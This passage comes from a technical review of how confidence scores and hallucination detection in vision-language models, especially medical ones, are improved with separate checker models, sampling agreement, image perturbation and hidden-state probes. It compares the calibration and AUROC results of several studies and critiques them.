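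Asadi and colleagues judged confidence by the wording and did not collect numerical scores for computing ECE or AUROC, so their results don't show whether these models would have given a lower percentage if asked for one. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses varied between attempts, which suggests that measuring agreement across samples might have caught some of them. Measurements that connect confidence scores to errors about images come mostly from open models, with a few closed ones from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and o3.

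## Checking the answer with a separate vision model

A second vision model can provide evidence missing from the answering model's confidence. BiomedParse, a model that outlines structures in medical images, could not find a lung in the brain scan where LLaVA-Med kept reporting lungs, and it gave the answer a confidence of zero. On a chest X-ray, BiomedParse drew a box around the lungs with a confidence of 100%.

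A checker like this tests location, not whether the first model used that part of the image. Location may be enough to estimate the chance that an answer is right if the checker is usually correct and doesn't fail on the same images as the first model.

### How the two scores are combined

Padhi and colleagues start from sampling agreement. They ask the model each question 20 times and turn the answers into a score between 0 and 1. They try four ways to compute the score: the average overlap in wording between pairs of answers, the number of distinct meanings, semantic entropy, and an entropy computed from the answers' probabilities without grouping the answers by meaning.

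A checker then compares each of the 20 answers with the image. Padhi and colleagues use three kinds of checker. Grounded SAM looks for the object named in a phrase and outlines it. CLIP turns the image and the text into vectors and measures how similar they are. The third is another vision-language model, which must reply "Yes", "No" or "Not sure" when asked whether the answer describes the image accurately. "Yes" counts as 1 and the other replies as 0, so 15 "Yes" replies for the 20 answers give an average of 0.75.

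The final confidence multiplies the agreement score by the checker's average score:

$$Conf = Conf_{baseline} \times Conf_{GM}^{(1/T)} + C$$

Here $Conf_{baseline}$ is the agreement score and $Conf_{GM}$ is the checker's average. $T$ controls how much a middling checker score lowers the confidence. With $T = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so a checker score of 0.75 becomes 0.56. Padhi and colleagues call this temperature scaling, but a higher $T$ raises confidence here, whereas in the usual procedure it lowers confidence in the top answer. The constant $C$ offsets the drop from multiplying two numbers below 1. The researchers choose $T$ and $C$ on 20% of the questions, test on the other 80%, and average the results over five random splits.

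### Results on photographs and medical images

Padhi and colleagues tested LLaVA on VQAv2, a collection of questions about ordinary photographs, and LLaVA-Med on Slake. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for agreement alone, agreement after rescaling with its own $T$, and the full formula with the best and the worst checker.

| Dataset and agreement measure | Agreement alone | Rescaled | Best checker | Worst checker |
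|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, wording overlap | 0.169 | 0.081 | 0.045 (CLIP, Llama 3.2 Vision) | 0.061 (Qwen2-VL) |
| VQAv2, distinct meanings | 0.410 | 0.246 | 0.125 (Qwen2-VL) | 0.143 (CLIP, Grounded SAM) |
| VQAv2, semantic entropy | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.029 (Llama 3.2 Vision) | 0.073 (Qwen2-VL) |
| VQAv2, ungrouped entropy | 0.445 | 0.190 | 0.096 (Llama 3.2 Vision) | 0.119 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Slake, wording overlap | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.004 (BiomedCLIP) | 0.038 (Biomed-Qwen2-VL) |
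| Slake, distinct meanings | 0.426 | 0.201 | 0.007 (BiomedCLIP) | 0.132 (Biomed-Qwen2-VL) |
| Slake, semantic entropy | 0.376 | 0.222 | 0.008 (BiomedCLIP) | 0.247 (Biomed-Qwen2-VL) |
| Slake, ungrouped entropy | 0.390 | 0.215 | 0.007 (BiomedCLIP) | 0.217 (Biomed-Qwen2-VL) |

On VQAv2, every checker gave a lower ECE than the rescaled agreement score. On Slake, BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, brought ECE almost to zero. But Biomed-Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model also adapted to medicine, gave a higher ECE than rescaling alone for three of the four agreement measures. Llama 3.2 Vision, which has no such medical training, did much better, with ECEs from 0.010 to 0.021.

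Padhi and colleagues suggest that synthetic training data may have weakened Biomed-Qwen2-VL. Another possible explanation is that the model approves nearly every answer. In the extreme case, a checker that outputs "Yes" for all 20 answers has an average of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so no value of $T$ makes the agreement score less overconfident.

### How much the constant does

The fitted values of $T$ and $C$ cast doubt on how much of the improvement comes from checking the image. On VQAv2, the average $C$ was 0.5 in 13 of the 16 combinations of checker and agreement measure. An answer that the checker rejects all 20 times then still gets a confidence of 0.5. At the other end, the score can exceed 1. Take wording overlap with Llama 3.2 Vision, where $T$ is 0.3 and $C$ is 0.5. If the agreement score is 0.9 and the checker approves 18 of the 20 answers, the confidence is

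$$0.9 \times 0.9^{1/0.3} + 0.5 \approx 1.13$$

Padhi and colleagues do not mention capping the score at 1, which would be necessary to read it as a probability. With a floor of 0.5, the score can never indicate that an answer is probably wrong. That floor may be reasonable for LLaVA on VQAv2, since the model answers most of the questions correctly and some of the rejected answers will be right.

The Slake results are harder to credit to grounding. With BiomedCLIP, the fitted values were $T = 0.1$ and $C = 0.2$ for all four agreement measures. A $T$ of 0.1 raises the checker's score to the tenth power, so any score below 0.7 shrinks to less than 0.03. Unless BiomedCLIP gave very high similarity scores, nearly every answer got a confidence between 0.20 and 0.23, regardless of how well the samples agreed. LLaVA-Med was wrong on most Slake questions. If it was right on about a fifth of them,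 we would expect this nearly constant confidence to produce a very low ECE, which is the constant-confidence trap.

The rescaled scores used for comparison fit this explanation well. Three of them also had a $T$ of 0.1, which pushes most agreement scores towards zero, and had no added constant to raise them. If confidence is near zero and accuracy is about 20%, ECE is about 0.2, and the three measured values were 0.201, 0.215 and 0.222. Adding 0.2 to every score might have removed most of the error without any checker. The experiment would need that control because the full formula has two fitted numbers and the comparison has only one.

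A near-constant score could still rank the answers well if the small differences between 0.20 and 0.23 followed correctness. Padhi and colleagues don't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones. Multiplying by a second score could improve the ranking because, unlike rescaling, it can change the order of the answers. The results are more promising on VQAv2 than on Slake. With semantic entropy, rescaling alone left the ECE at 0.108, and three checkers reduced it to below 0.04, though the constant may account for part of the gain here too.

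### What a checker can look for

The checker in this method receives the answer but not the question. For example, Padhi and colleagues print a VQAv2 question about whether most of the people are wearing hats, to which the correct answer is "No". Grounded SAM cannot outline "No", and CLIP's similarity between the word and the photograph would mean little. A vision-language model asked whether "No" accurately describes an image has little more information to use. If LLaVA replies with a full sentence, the checker has a claim to test, so the quality of the check depends partly on how fully LLaVA answers.

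Short positive answers cause a different problem. Another of the printed questions asks for the colour of an engine, and the answer is "Red". A checker that receives only "red" may approve it because of a red jacket elsewhere in the picture. It can then locate "red" perfectly even though the answer is wrong. The same applies to "left", "two" or the name of any object that is in the picture but isn't the one in the question.

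Some answers depend on facts that no image contains. Slake includes questions that require medical knowledge as well as questions about what is visible. Suppose an image shows a heart and the question asks what the organ does. The checker could confirm that the image contains a heart, but no region corresponds to the answer "it pumps blood". A low score for that answer is therefore a poor reason to doubt it.

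Combining the question and the answer into one statement, such as "most of the people are not wearing hats", solves the first two problems but not the third. Claims of absence also remain difficult for any model that works by drawing boxes, because when "there is no fracture" is correct, there is nothing to draw a box around.

### When both models make the same mistake

A second model adds information only if it treats right and wrong answers differently. Take a model that is right 70% of the time and a checker that approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the checker approves 63 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so the chance that an approved answer is right is

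$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 0.875$$

Now suppose the checker has the same language prior as the first model and approves 80% of the wrong answers. It approves 63 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so the chance that an approved answer is right falls to 72%, only about two points above the 70% that the user had before. The checker rejects 13 answers, of which 7 are right, so a user who discarded them would lose more right answers than wrong ones.

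| Per 100 answers | Mostly independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers approved | 9 | 24 |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 87.5% | 72% |
| Chance that a rejected answer is right | 25% | 54% |

The checker approves right answers at the same rate in both columns, but its value depends on the ratio of that rate to the rate at which it approves wrong answers. This ratio is 3 in the first column and about 1.1 in the second. It is therefore risky to measure a checker on one model's errors and then use it on another's. A developer who relied on a 30% rate measured on a different model's errors would assign a confidence of 0.875 to answers that are right only 72% of the time.

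A checker can make the same errors as the model it checks. All five leading models that Vo and colleagues tested usually gave the ordinary number of legs for animals with an extra one, so any of them would probably have approved another's wrong count. Padhi and colleagues used CLIP to check LLaVA, which itself uses a CLIP model as its vision encoder. If that encoder loses a detail, the checker may miss it too. Sharing an encoder matters less when the language model causes the error, as it did for the animal legs. Choosing a checker with a different encoder and different training data should reduce the shared errors, but a developer has to measure how often the checker approves the first model's mistakes to know how much this helps.

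### A checker that never receives the image

A second model can improve ECE without access to the image. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, tested a procedure modelled on police interrogation. The researchers ask the vision-language model to answer a medical question and state its confidence, warning that it will be punished for a confident wrong answer. They then challenge the answer and collect the model's reply. Llama 3 8B, a text-only language model, uses the question, the answer, the stated confidence and the reply to produce a new confidence.

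They used 1,179 closed questions, which have a fixed set of possible answers, from three collections of medical images. The table compares ordinary stated confidence with confidence after the interrogation, averaged over the collections.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0.443 | 0.262 | 0.495 | 0.551 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.564 | 0.570 |
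| Molmo 7B | 0.277 | 0.198 | 0.519 | 0.553 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.256 | 0.145 | 0.496 | 0.593 |

ECE fell by about 40% on average, but the ranking of answers remained poor. For LLaVA-NeXT the AUROC barely moved. For MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason before answering, simply asking for several guesses with a probability for each gave a slightly better AUROC, 0.608, though its ECE was higher, at 0.196. The likeliest explanation is that the text model lowered nearly all the confidences, which helps when a model is badly overconfident but doesn't pick out its errors. (The challenged model still has the image, so its reply may pass on a little visual information.)

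The result is a useful comparison for Padhi and colleagues' work, because if a checker without the image can remove two-fifths of the calibration error, a similar reduction by a checker with the image isn't evidence that looking at the image helped. A text-only judge is also the extreme case of a shared prior, because it can reject only answers that sound implausible.

### Adding a hallucination score to the confidence

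*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* is the most thorough test of whether a signal tied to the image improves a confidence score, and it reports both calibration and discrimination. Its method, hallucination-aware calibration, takes a separate score from how the answering model behaves on a slightly altered image, rather than from a second vision model. The score therefore tests dependence on the image instead of location. But the method's way of combining that score with the confidence would work equally well with a score from a separate vision model.

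The researchers tested eight open models: three sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and two of LLaVA-NeXT. The 1,342 open questions and 670 yes/no questions came from VQA-RAD, the English part of Slake, and VQA-Med-2019. They measured confidence both as the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed and as the percentage the model stated. They used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to mark the open answers against the reference answers.

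All eight models were overconfident when agreement served as the measure of confidence. Qwen3-VL 8B was right on 60.5% of the questions with a mean confidence of 94.3%. The 32-billion-parameter version was right on 65.1% with a mean confidence of 95.4%, so it was more accurate but hardly better calibrated. Strict marking may exaggerate these gaps somewhat. A human expert checked 125 of the marked answers, chosen to include every case where three judges disagreed, and found that Qwen3-4B, which did the marking, had wrongly rejected 19 answers and wrongly accepted 6.

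A simple method called Platt scaling removed most of the overconfidence. It fits a curve with two adjustable numbers that turns the raw confidence into a probability. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes/no questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. The interrogation achieved a much smaller reduction on broadly similar questions, although Platt scaling needs a set of marked answers. Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged, as does any rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

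To improve the order, the researchers added a hallucination score called VASE. The model answers ten times with the original image and ten times with a version altered so slightly that its medical content stays the same. The method groups the answers by meaning, contrasts the two sets, and computes an entropy from the result. A higher value indicates a greater risk that the answer is not grounded in the image. With $c$ as the confidence and $h$ as the hallucination score, the new confidence is

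$$s(c, h) = \sigma(a \cdot c + b \cdot h + d)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit $a$, $b$ and $d$ on marked answers. A second version multiplies the confidence by a factor that shrinks as $h$ grows, and it performed about equally well:

$$s(c, h) = c \cdot \sigma(-\alpha h + \beta)$$

The first formula can rank a less confident answer above a more confident one. If the fit gives $a = 3$, $b = -2$ and $d = -1$, an answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a hallucination score of 1.2 gets 0.37, while one with a confidence of 0.90 and a hallucination score of 0.2 gets 0.79. A higher hallucination score did not raise the result in any of the researchers' 160 fits.

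The next table gives AUROC before and after applying the hallucination score, and the calibration error with Platt scaling alone and with the first formula. The calibration error is ACE, a variant of ECE that puts an equal number of answers in each bin. The study uses ACE because severely overconfident models leave most of ECE's bins nearly empty.

| Questions and model | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, stated | ACE, agreement | ACE, stated |
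|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.643 → 0.750 | 0.710 → 0.771 | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.095 → 0.075 |
| Open, InternVL3 8B | 0.764 → 0.789 | 0.614 → 0.742 | 0.094 → 0.094 | 0.102 → 0.087 |
| Open, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.706 → 0.725 | 0.603 → 0.703 | 0.082 → 0.096 | 0.104 → 0.083 |
| Yes/no, Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.551 → 0.639 | 0.600 → 0.608 | 0.108 → 0.101 | 0.109 → 0.108 |
| Yes/no, InternVL3 8B | 0.663 → 0.677 | 0.522 → 0.545 | 0.116 → 0.114 | 0.094 → 0.096 |
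| Yes/no, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.598 → 0.597 | 0.558 → 0.547 | 0.127 → 0.124 | 0.123 → 0.140 |

Across all eight models, AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average and by 7.3 points on open questions. Calibration stayed about as good as with Platt scaling. On yes/no questions the gains were inconsistent, probably because the hallucination score was only weakly related to correctness there (a correlation of about −0.2, compared with nearly −0.5 on open questions). Replacing VASE as the second signal with the gap between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" raised AUROC on these questions by a further 15 points for Qwen3-VL 8B and 6 points for InternVL3 8B.

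The largest gains were for stated confidence on open questions, but some of them may have little to do with the altered image. VASE requires 20 sampled answers, while stated confidence alone uses none, so some of the improvement could come from sampling. Semantic entropy, which needs only the original image, reached an AUROC of 0.751 for InternVL3 8B and 0.723 for LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Stated confidence combined with VASE did slightly worse for both models. The combination clearly beat semantic entropy only for Qwen3-VL 8B, at about 0.77 compared with 0.67.

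Still, the gains in AUROC are stronger evidence than a low ECE alone, because neither a constant confidence score nor rescaling could have produced them. The method also needs few marked answers. Using 10 to 25 gave most of the benefit, and using more than 100 to 200 hardly changed the results.

### Checking claims one at a time

A checker has to test claims one at a time to show which claim in a medical report or a long description is wrong. Pritish Sahu, Karan Sikka and Ajay Divakaran built an early system that does this, Pelican, in 2024. As Padhi and colleagues describe it, Pelican turns the question and answer into a claim, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and compares these with the objects that a detection model finds in the image. "Two dogs are lying on the sofa" would become separate claims about the dogs, the sofa, the number of dogs and their position. Because Pelican builds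 the claim from the question as well as the answer, it can check even a one-word answer such as "No".

Splitting a description into separate claims makes errors easier to find but gives the checker more chances to be wrong. If a checker correctly accepts a true claim 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one claim in about 19% of entirely true descriptions that contain four claims.

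In *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, Song, Qin and colleagues (2026) developed a version for CT and MRI scans. GPT-4.1-mini first extracts the things a report mentions, such as organs and lesions. A small checker then looks for each one and returns a box $b^+$ and a confidence $s^+$. The checker is based on Qwen3-VL 2B, which the researchers trained on 33,266 examples of medical images with boxes.

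A checker told to find a left kidney may draw a box even when the scan doesn't contain one. Song and colleagues therefore also ask it to find something that shouldn't be in the same place, such as the right kidney, which gives a second box $b^-$ with confidence $s^-$. They combine the results into an uncertainty score:

$$U = 1 - (s^+ - IoU \cdot s^-)$$

$IoU$ is the overlap between the two boxes, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). If the checker puts the left and right kidneys in the same place, it probably hasn't recognised either, and $U$ rises. In one example, it found a brain tumour with confidence 0.839 and found nothing for "a normal brain", so $U$ was 0.161. In another, a report mentioned a normal right kidney that wasn't in the scan. The checker drew a box for the kidney with confidence 0.536, but also found a "thoracic cavity" with confidence 0.954 in an overlapping area. That raised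 $U$ to 0.815, and the system flagged the claim.

The test used 1,904 pairs of scans and reports from four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and about half of the reports contained a hallucination. On MRI scans, the method found 92–97% of the hallucinated reports, and 90–94% of the reports it flagged were hallucinated. On CT scans, it found only 60–63% of the hallucinated reports, and its flags were correct 60–68% of the time. Flagging at random would have been correct about half the time.

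Song and colleagues measured $s^+$ in two ways, either by sampling several boxes and checking how much they overlap or by using the probabilities of the tokens that make up the box. With the full method, both versions separated hallucinated from supported reports with an AUROC of about 0.88. Without the second search, the token version fell only to 0.840, but the sampling version fell to 0.357, well below chance, because the checker drew more consistent boxes for things that weren't there than for things that were. This is the same failure as LLaVA-Med's repeated "lung", which the checker was supposed to catch.

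The recovery from 0.357 to 0.88 may partly reflect how the researchers built the test. They induced hallucinations with labels that exclude the correct one, rather than collecting hallucinations the models produced by themselves, and the second search uses the same kind of opposites. If a false report places a finding on the left and the scan shows it on the right, the second search may be a search for the correct answer. Natural hallucinations won't always have a clear opposite. The score $U$ is also not a probability, since it exceeds 1 whenever $IoU \cdot s^-$ is larger than $s^+$, and Song and colleagues don't report its calibration.

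A box can be useful even when it isn't treated as proof. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents CLEAR, a method that uses a separate model to locate a region for each phrase of a medical answer and then disrupts that region. The original model answers again with the altered image, and comparing the two answers shows whether its first answer depended on that region. Because the locating model may be wrong, the researchers treat its box only as a place to test, and they alter the whole image when it finds no valid box.

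### Letting the model check its own claims

A second vision model costs money to run and may handle unfamiliar images badly. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, leave it out. In their method, TACO, a language model without access to the image splits an answer into single facts and turns each into a yes/no question, such as "Is there a truck?" It then rewords each question several times. The original vision-language model answers all the versions, and the majority answer $\bar{a}$ stands. One confidence score is the share of the $n$ answers that match the majority. The other also weights each matching answer by the probability $\hat{p}$ that the model gave it:

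$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = \bar{a}] \cdot \hat{p}(\hat{a}_i \mid q_i, v)$$

where $q_i$ is one wording of the question and $v$ is the image. If four of five answers are "Yes", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the first score is 0.80 and the second is 0.68. The language model finally rewrites the original answer to agree with the majority answers.

TACO reduced hallucinations in descriptions. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's responses with a hallucination fell from 49.5% to 28.8%, while the share of objects covered fell slightly, from 51.1% to 49.0%. For CogVLM2, a stronger model, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 50.9% to about 37%. The self-check can work because mentioning an object in a description is a different task from confirming it when asked directly. A model may mention a fork when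 describing a dinner table because such descriptions often include one, but still answer "No" when asked whether there is a fork.

The results on questions that were already simple are less consistent. POPE asks whether a named object is in a photograph. On its hardest set, where the absent objects are chosen to seem plausible, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.9%. CogVLM2's accuracy rose by less than a point on the hardest set and fell by about a point on the easiest. Part of LLaVA's gain also seems to have another source. On the easiest set, its accuracy rose from 83.5% to 89.0% even without the rewording, although TACO leaves a single yes/no question unchanged. A difference in how the researchers sampled or read the answers might explain this.

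Liu and colleagues describe TACO as improving calibration, but their main results measure accuracy and hallucination rates, and they report neither ECE nor AUROC. Their closest evidence of better calibration is that the reworded questions produced more disagreement when the majority answer was wrong. The difference was highly statistically significant, but with thousands of questions even a small difference would be, so this result doesn't show how well disagreement would identify individual errors. Wording can also cause disagreement. Both models often misread negative questions such as "Isn't there a ball in the image?", so TACO uses only positive ones.

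Shared errors are most likely when a model checks its own answers. Rewording a question changes the text but not the model's bias about what the image shows. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" hardly changed models' answers about unusual numbers of parts, so five wordings of "Does this dog have four legs?" may well produce five confident wrong answers. The method can also take a lot of computation, since an answer with ten facts and five wordings of each requires 50 further calls to the vision-language model. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest combining self-checks with a specialised vision model, but they have not yet tested this.

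## Removing or altering the image

TACO rewords the question but leaves the image unchanged. Researchers can also change the image, in one of two opposite ways, and compare the model's answers before and after.

A stability test changes the image without changing its meaning, for example by blurring it slightly. A reliable answer should stay the same. A removal test destroys the evidence, for example by replacing the image with a black rectangle. An answer based on the image should then change, or at least become less certain. Suppose a model answers "red" when asked the color of a bus. The answer passes both tests if the model repeats it for a slightly blurred photograph but not for a black rectangle. If the model also answers "red" for the black rectangle, the answer probably came from the question or the language prior.

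The same operation can serve either test. A blur that leaves a bus recognisable may erase its route number, and on an X-ray it may erase a hairline fracture. A developer who uses the same blur on the image for every question will sometimes remove the evidence needed to answer, and will then mistake a sensible change of answer for unreliability.

Each test also misses one kind of error. If a model recognises a dog and relies on the general fact that dogs have four legs, it will still answer "four" when a picture of a five-legged dog is slightly blurred, so the stability test passes a wrong answer. The removal test may pass an answer based on a misreading of the image, because that answer will also change when the image is removed.

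### Measuring how much the answer changes

Comparing only the final answers is a crude measure, since a model can become much less sure without changing its answer. A finer measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer. If $P(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ with the original image and $Q(a)$ is its probability with the altered one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

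$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{a} P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For example, take the question "Is there a truck in the picture?", with only two possible answers:

| Image | "Yes" | "No" | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Slightly blurred | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
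| Black | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The divergence for the black image is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. The model prefers "yes" in all three rows, but the black image changed its answer probabilities much more than the blur did.

The measure has no upper limit and no natural cut-off above which an answer counts as grounded, so a developer has to choose one from marked examples. It also depends on the direction of the comparison. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the last row gives 0.31 instead of 0.23. Most importantly, the formula doesn't contain the correct answer. The divergence would be 0.23 whether or not the picture showed a truck. (Researchers have also used KL divergence as a reward when training models to state their confidence.)

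### Matched changes to the image and the question

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) uses the stability test to detect wrong answers. The vision-language model first answers the original question with very little randomness. The researchers then make five copies of the image with increasing blur, and a small language model rewords the question five times with increasing freedom. They pair the mildest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest, and the vision-language model answers all five pairs.

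The method then computes the semantic entropy of the five answers and flags the original answer as a hallucination if the entropy is above 1. With natural logarithms, a split of three, one and one gives an entropy of 0.95, while a split of two, two and one gives 1.05. In effect, the method flags the original answer when no three of the five answers share a meaning.

This rule checks whether the five new answers agree with each other but doesn't compare them with the original answer. If the model first outputs "lung" and then outputs "brain" for all five altered pairs, the entropy is zero and the method accepts "lung".

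Zhang and colleagues tested ten open models on four benchmarks and compared the method with ordinary semantic entropy, which leaves the image and question unchanged. They measured detection accuracy, the share of answers that the method correctly flags or accepts. The table gives the average over the ten models.

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
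| MM-Vet | open | 65.3% | 71.8% |
| LLaVA-Bench | open | 62.3% | 72.0% |
| MMMU | multiple choice | 53.6% | 57.9% |
| ScienceQA | multiple choice | 72.8% | 75.4% |

VL-Uncertainty did better in all 40 comparisons. However, the gains were largest on the two smallest benchmarks, which have 218 and 60 questions, and detection accuracy is a poor measure when most answers are right or most are wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on MM-Vet, a rival method called GAVIE, in which a stronger model scores the answers, was only 23.4% accurate. Reversing all of GAVIE's verdicts would have given 76.6%, which is better than the 72.5% for semantic entropy and not far below the 82.1% for VL-Uncertainty. The most likely explanation is that LLaVA was wrong on most of these questions and GAVIE approved nearly all of its answers. If so, flagging every answer as wrong would have worked almost as well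 as the more elaborate methods.

With the same model and benchmark, accuracy depended heavily on the settings. Blur alone raised it from 72.5% to 77.1%, and rewording alone raised it to 74.3%. Using both raised it to 82.1%, but only with one range of blur and one rewording model. Three other ranges of blur gave 74–76%, and a larger rewording model gave 73.4%. Zhang and colleagues tried these alternatives on the same 218 questions they used for the reported result, so 82.1% is probably somewhat optimistic.

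They also compared blur with other changes to the image, each combined with rewording the question. Changes that remove or rearrange content did worst (67.4% for cropping and 64.7% for erasing a square), which supports the idea that a stability test should preserve the meaning. But preserving the meaning can't be the whole reason blur did well, because adding noise, sharpening and changing the brightness also preserve it, and they gave only 73–74%, no better than rewording the question alone.

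VL-Uncertainty is now mainly an early example of the approach. Its results don't include ECE or AUROC, so they can't be compared with those of most later methods, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues left it out of the seven methods they tested in 2026. The closest later evidence is the medical study of VASE. There, stated confidence combined with a score from slightly altered images clearly beat ordinary semantic entropy for only one of three models. Slightly altering the image may help, but much of the benefit seems to come from asking the model several times.

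### Training a probe with a black image

*Grounded or Guessing?* introduces a removal test called Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR). Khanmohammadi and colleagues use a black image to train a confidence score, but not when the system is in use.

The score comes from the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, a vector computed just before the model starts to answer. For each training question, the researchers record this vector once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. They also record whether the model answered correctly with the real image. A small separate network, called a probe, then learns to turn the vector into a confidence between 0 and 1, while the vision-language model stays unchanged.

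The training minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{bce} + \beta L_{brier} + \lambda L_{rank}$$

The first, binary cross-entropy, penalises low confidence in right answers and high confidence in wrong ones, with weights that make the two groups count equally. The second is the Brier score. Both use only the real image. The ranking loss adds the comparison with the black image:

$$L_{rank} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \, \max\left(0,\; \gamma - (\hat{p}_i^{\,real} - \hat{p}_i^{\,black})\right)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

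Here $y_i$ is 1 if the model answered question $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and $\hat{p}_i^{\,real}$ and $\hat{p}_i^{\,black}$ are the probe's confidences for the two vectors. The margin $\gamma$ sets how far apart they should be. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the probe gives a right answer a confidence of 0.80 with the real image. If it gives 0.75 with the black image, the gap is 0.05 and the loss is 0.05. If it gives 0.60, the gap is 0.20, which exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero. Wrong answers don't contribute to the loss, since there is no reason to want the image to raise confidence in them.

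The ranking loss can affect confidence on real images because the same probe scores both vectors. The probe learns to give low confidence to vectors that resemble those produced by a black image. When a user later asks about a real photograph, the probe needs only that photograph's vector, so the system runs the vision-language model once instead of the five or twenty times that sampling methods need.

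The confidence is also available before the model has written anything, so a system could decline a question or pass it to a person without generating an answer. However, the score depends only on the question and image, so if the model can give either of two answers, both get the same confidence.

### The VLCB benchmark and the average results

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 questions from GQA, a set of short-answer questions about everyday photographs, and used another 5,000 to choose the settings. They then tested it on 30,514 questions from seven sources, six of them not used in training. The test questions cover medical images, financial charts, university-level problems and the presence of objects in photographs. The resulting benchmark, VLCB, includes answers from five open models with 4.5 to 27 billion active parameters. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and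 its grades matched human labels on 98.3% of a sample of 350.

The table gives averages over the five models. All measures are percentages, so an AUROC of 78.63% is the same as 0.786.

| Method | How it gets a confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | asks the model whether its answer is true | 38.04% | 39.80% | 55.66% |
| Self-Probing | asks the model how sure it is in a second query | 27.51% | 29.79% | 65.63% |
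| InternalInspector | a larger probe that reads all the layers | 8.30% | 19.88% | 74.85% |
| P(I Know) | a small probe without the black image | 9.31% | 19.43% | 76.57% |
| BICR | a small probe trained with the black image | 7.09% | 18.41% | 78.63% |

Most of the improvement over asking the model comes from reading its hidden state, and the black image adds a smaller gain. The fairest comparison is with P(I Know), because it had the same type of network as BICR and the same search for good settings. BICR's AUROC was 2.06 points higher than P(I Know)'s, and its ECE was 2.22 points lower.

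About two points of AUROC is a better estimate of what the black image adds than the 3.32 points BICR lost when its ranking loss was removed. Without either of its two extra losses, BICR scored 75.25%, lower than the 76.57% for P(I Know), although both were then learning only from right and wrong answers. The reduced version may have suffered from settings chosen for the full method, which could also have made the 3.32-point drop larger.

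The ranking loss made the most practical difference at fairly high confidence. Among answers that the probe gave a 70–80% chance of being right, about 72% were right with the ranking loss and 64% without it. BICR's lowest estimates were too low, as 23% of the answers it gave less than a 10% chance were right.

### Results on individual test sources

The average ECE is low partly because errors cancel out. The next table gives ECE for each test source, again averaged over the five models.

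| Test source | Questions | BICR | InternalInspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (everyday photographs) | 12,568 | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 9,000 | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| GMAI-MMBench (medical images) | 4,549 | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, 10 options (university-level) | 1,725 | 19.4% | 34.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | 1,720 | 14.9% | 27.0% |
| MME-Finance (financial charts) | 892 | 16.6% | 18.4% |
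| LLaVA-in-the-Wild (open questions) | 60 | 24.4% | 23.1% |

The pooled ECE is 7.09%, while every individual source has an ECE of at least 7.1%. The methods tended to be slightly underconfident on POPE and overconfident on the harder benchmarks, and these errors offset each other when the sources are pooled. A hospital that used BICR only on medical images should expect an ECE closer to 14% than to 7%. It might reduce this error by using labelled scans to rescale the confidence scores.

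BICR's gain in AUROC also depends on pooling the test questions, 71% of which come from GQA and POPE. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave each source equal weight, they found no statistically significant difference in AUROC between BICR and P(I Know), though BICR was still better calibrated. Part of the pooled gain may come from lower confidence on the harder benchmarks, which is more useful to someone whose questions vary widely in difficulty than to someone who works with only one kind of image.

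The researchers report the smallest gains on POPE and suggest that models can learn to answer its yes/no questions largely from text. BICR was less well calibrated there than P(I Know), which had an ECE of 2.9%. The black image may also be a poor comparison for many of these questions. If a photograph contains no truck, "no" is the right answer for both the photograph and the black image, but the ranking loss still requires the probe to be more confident with the photograph.

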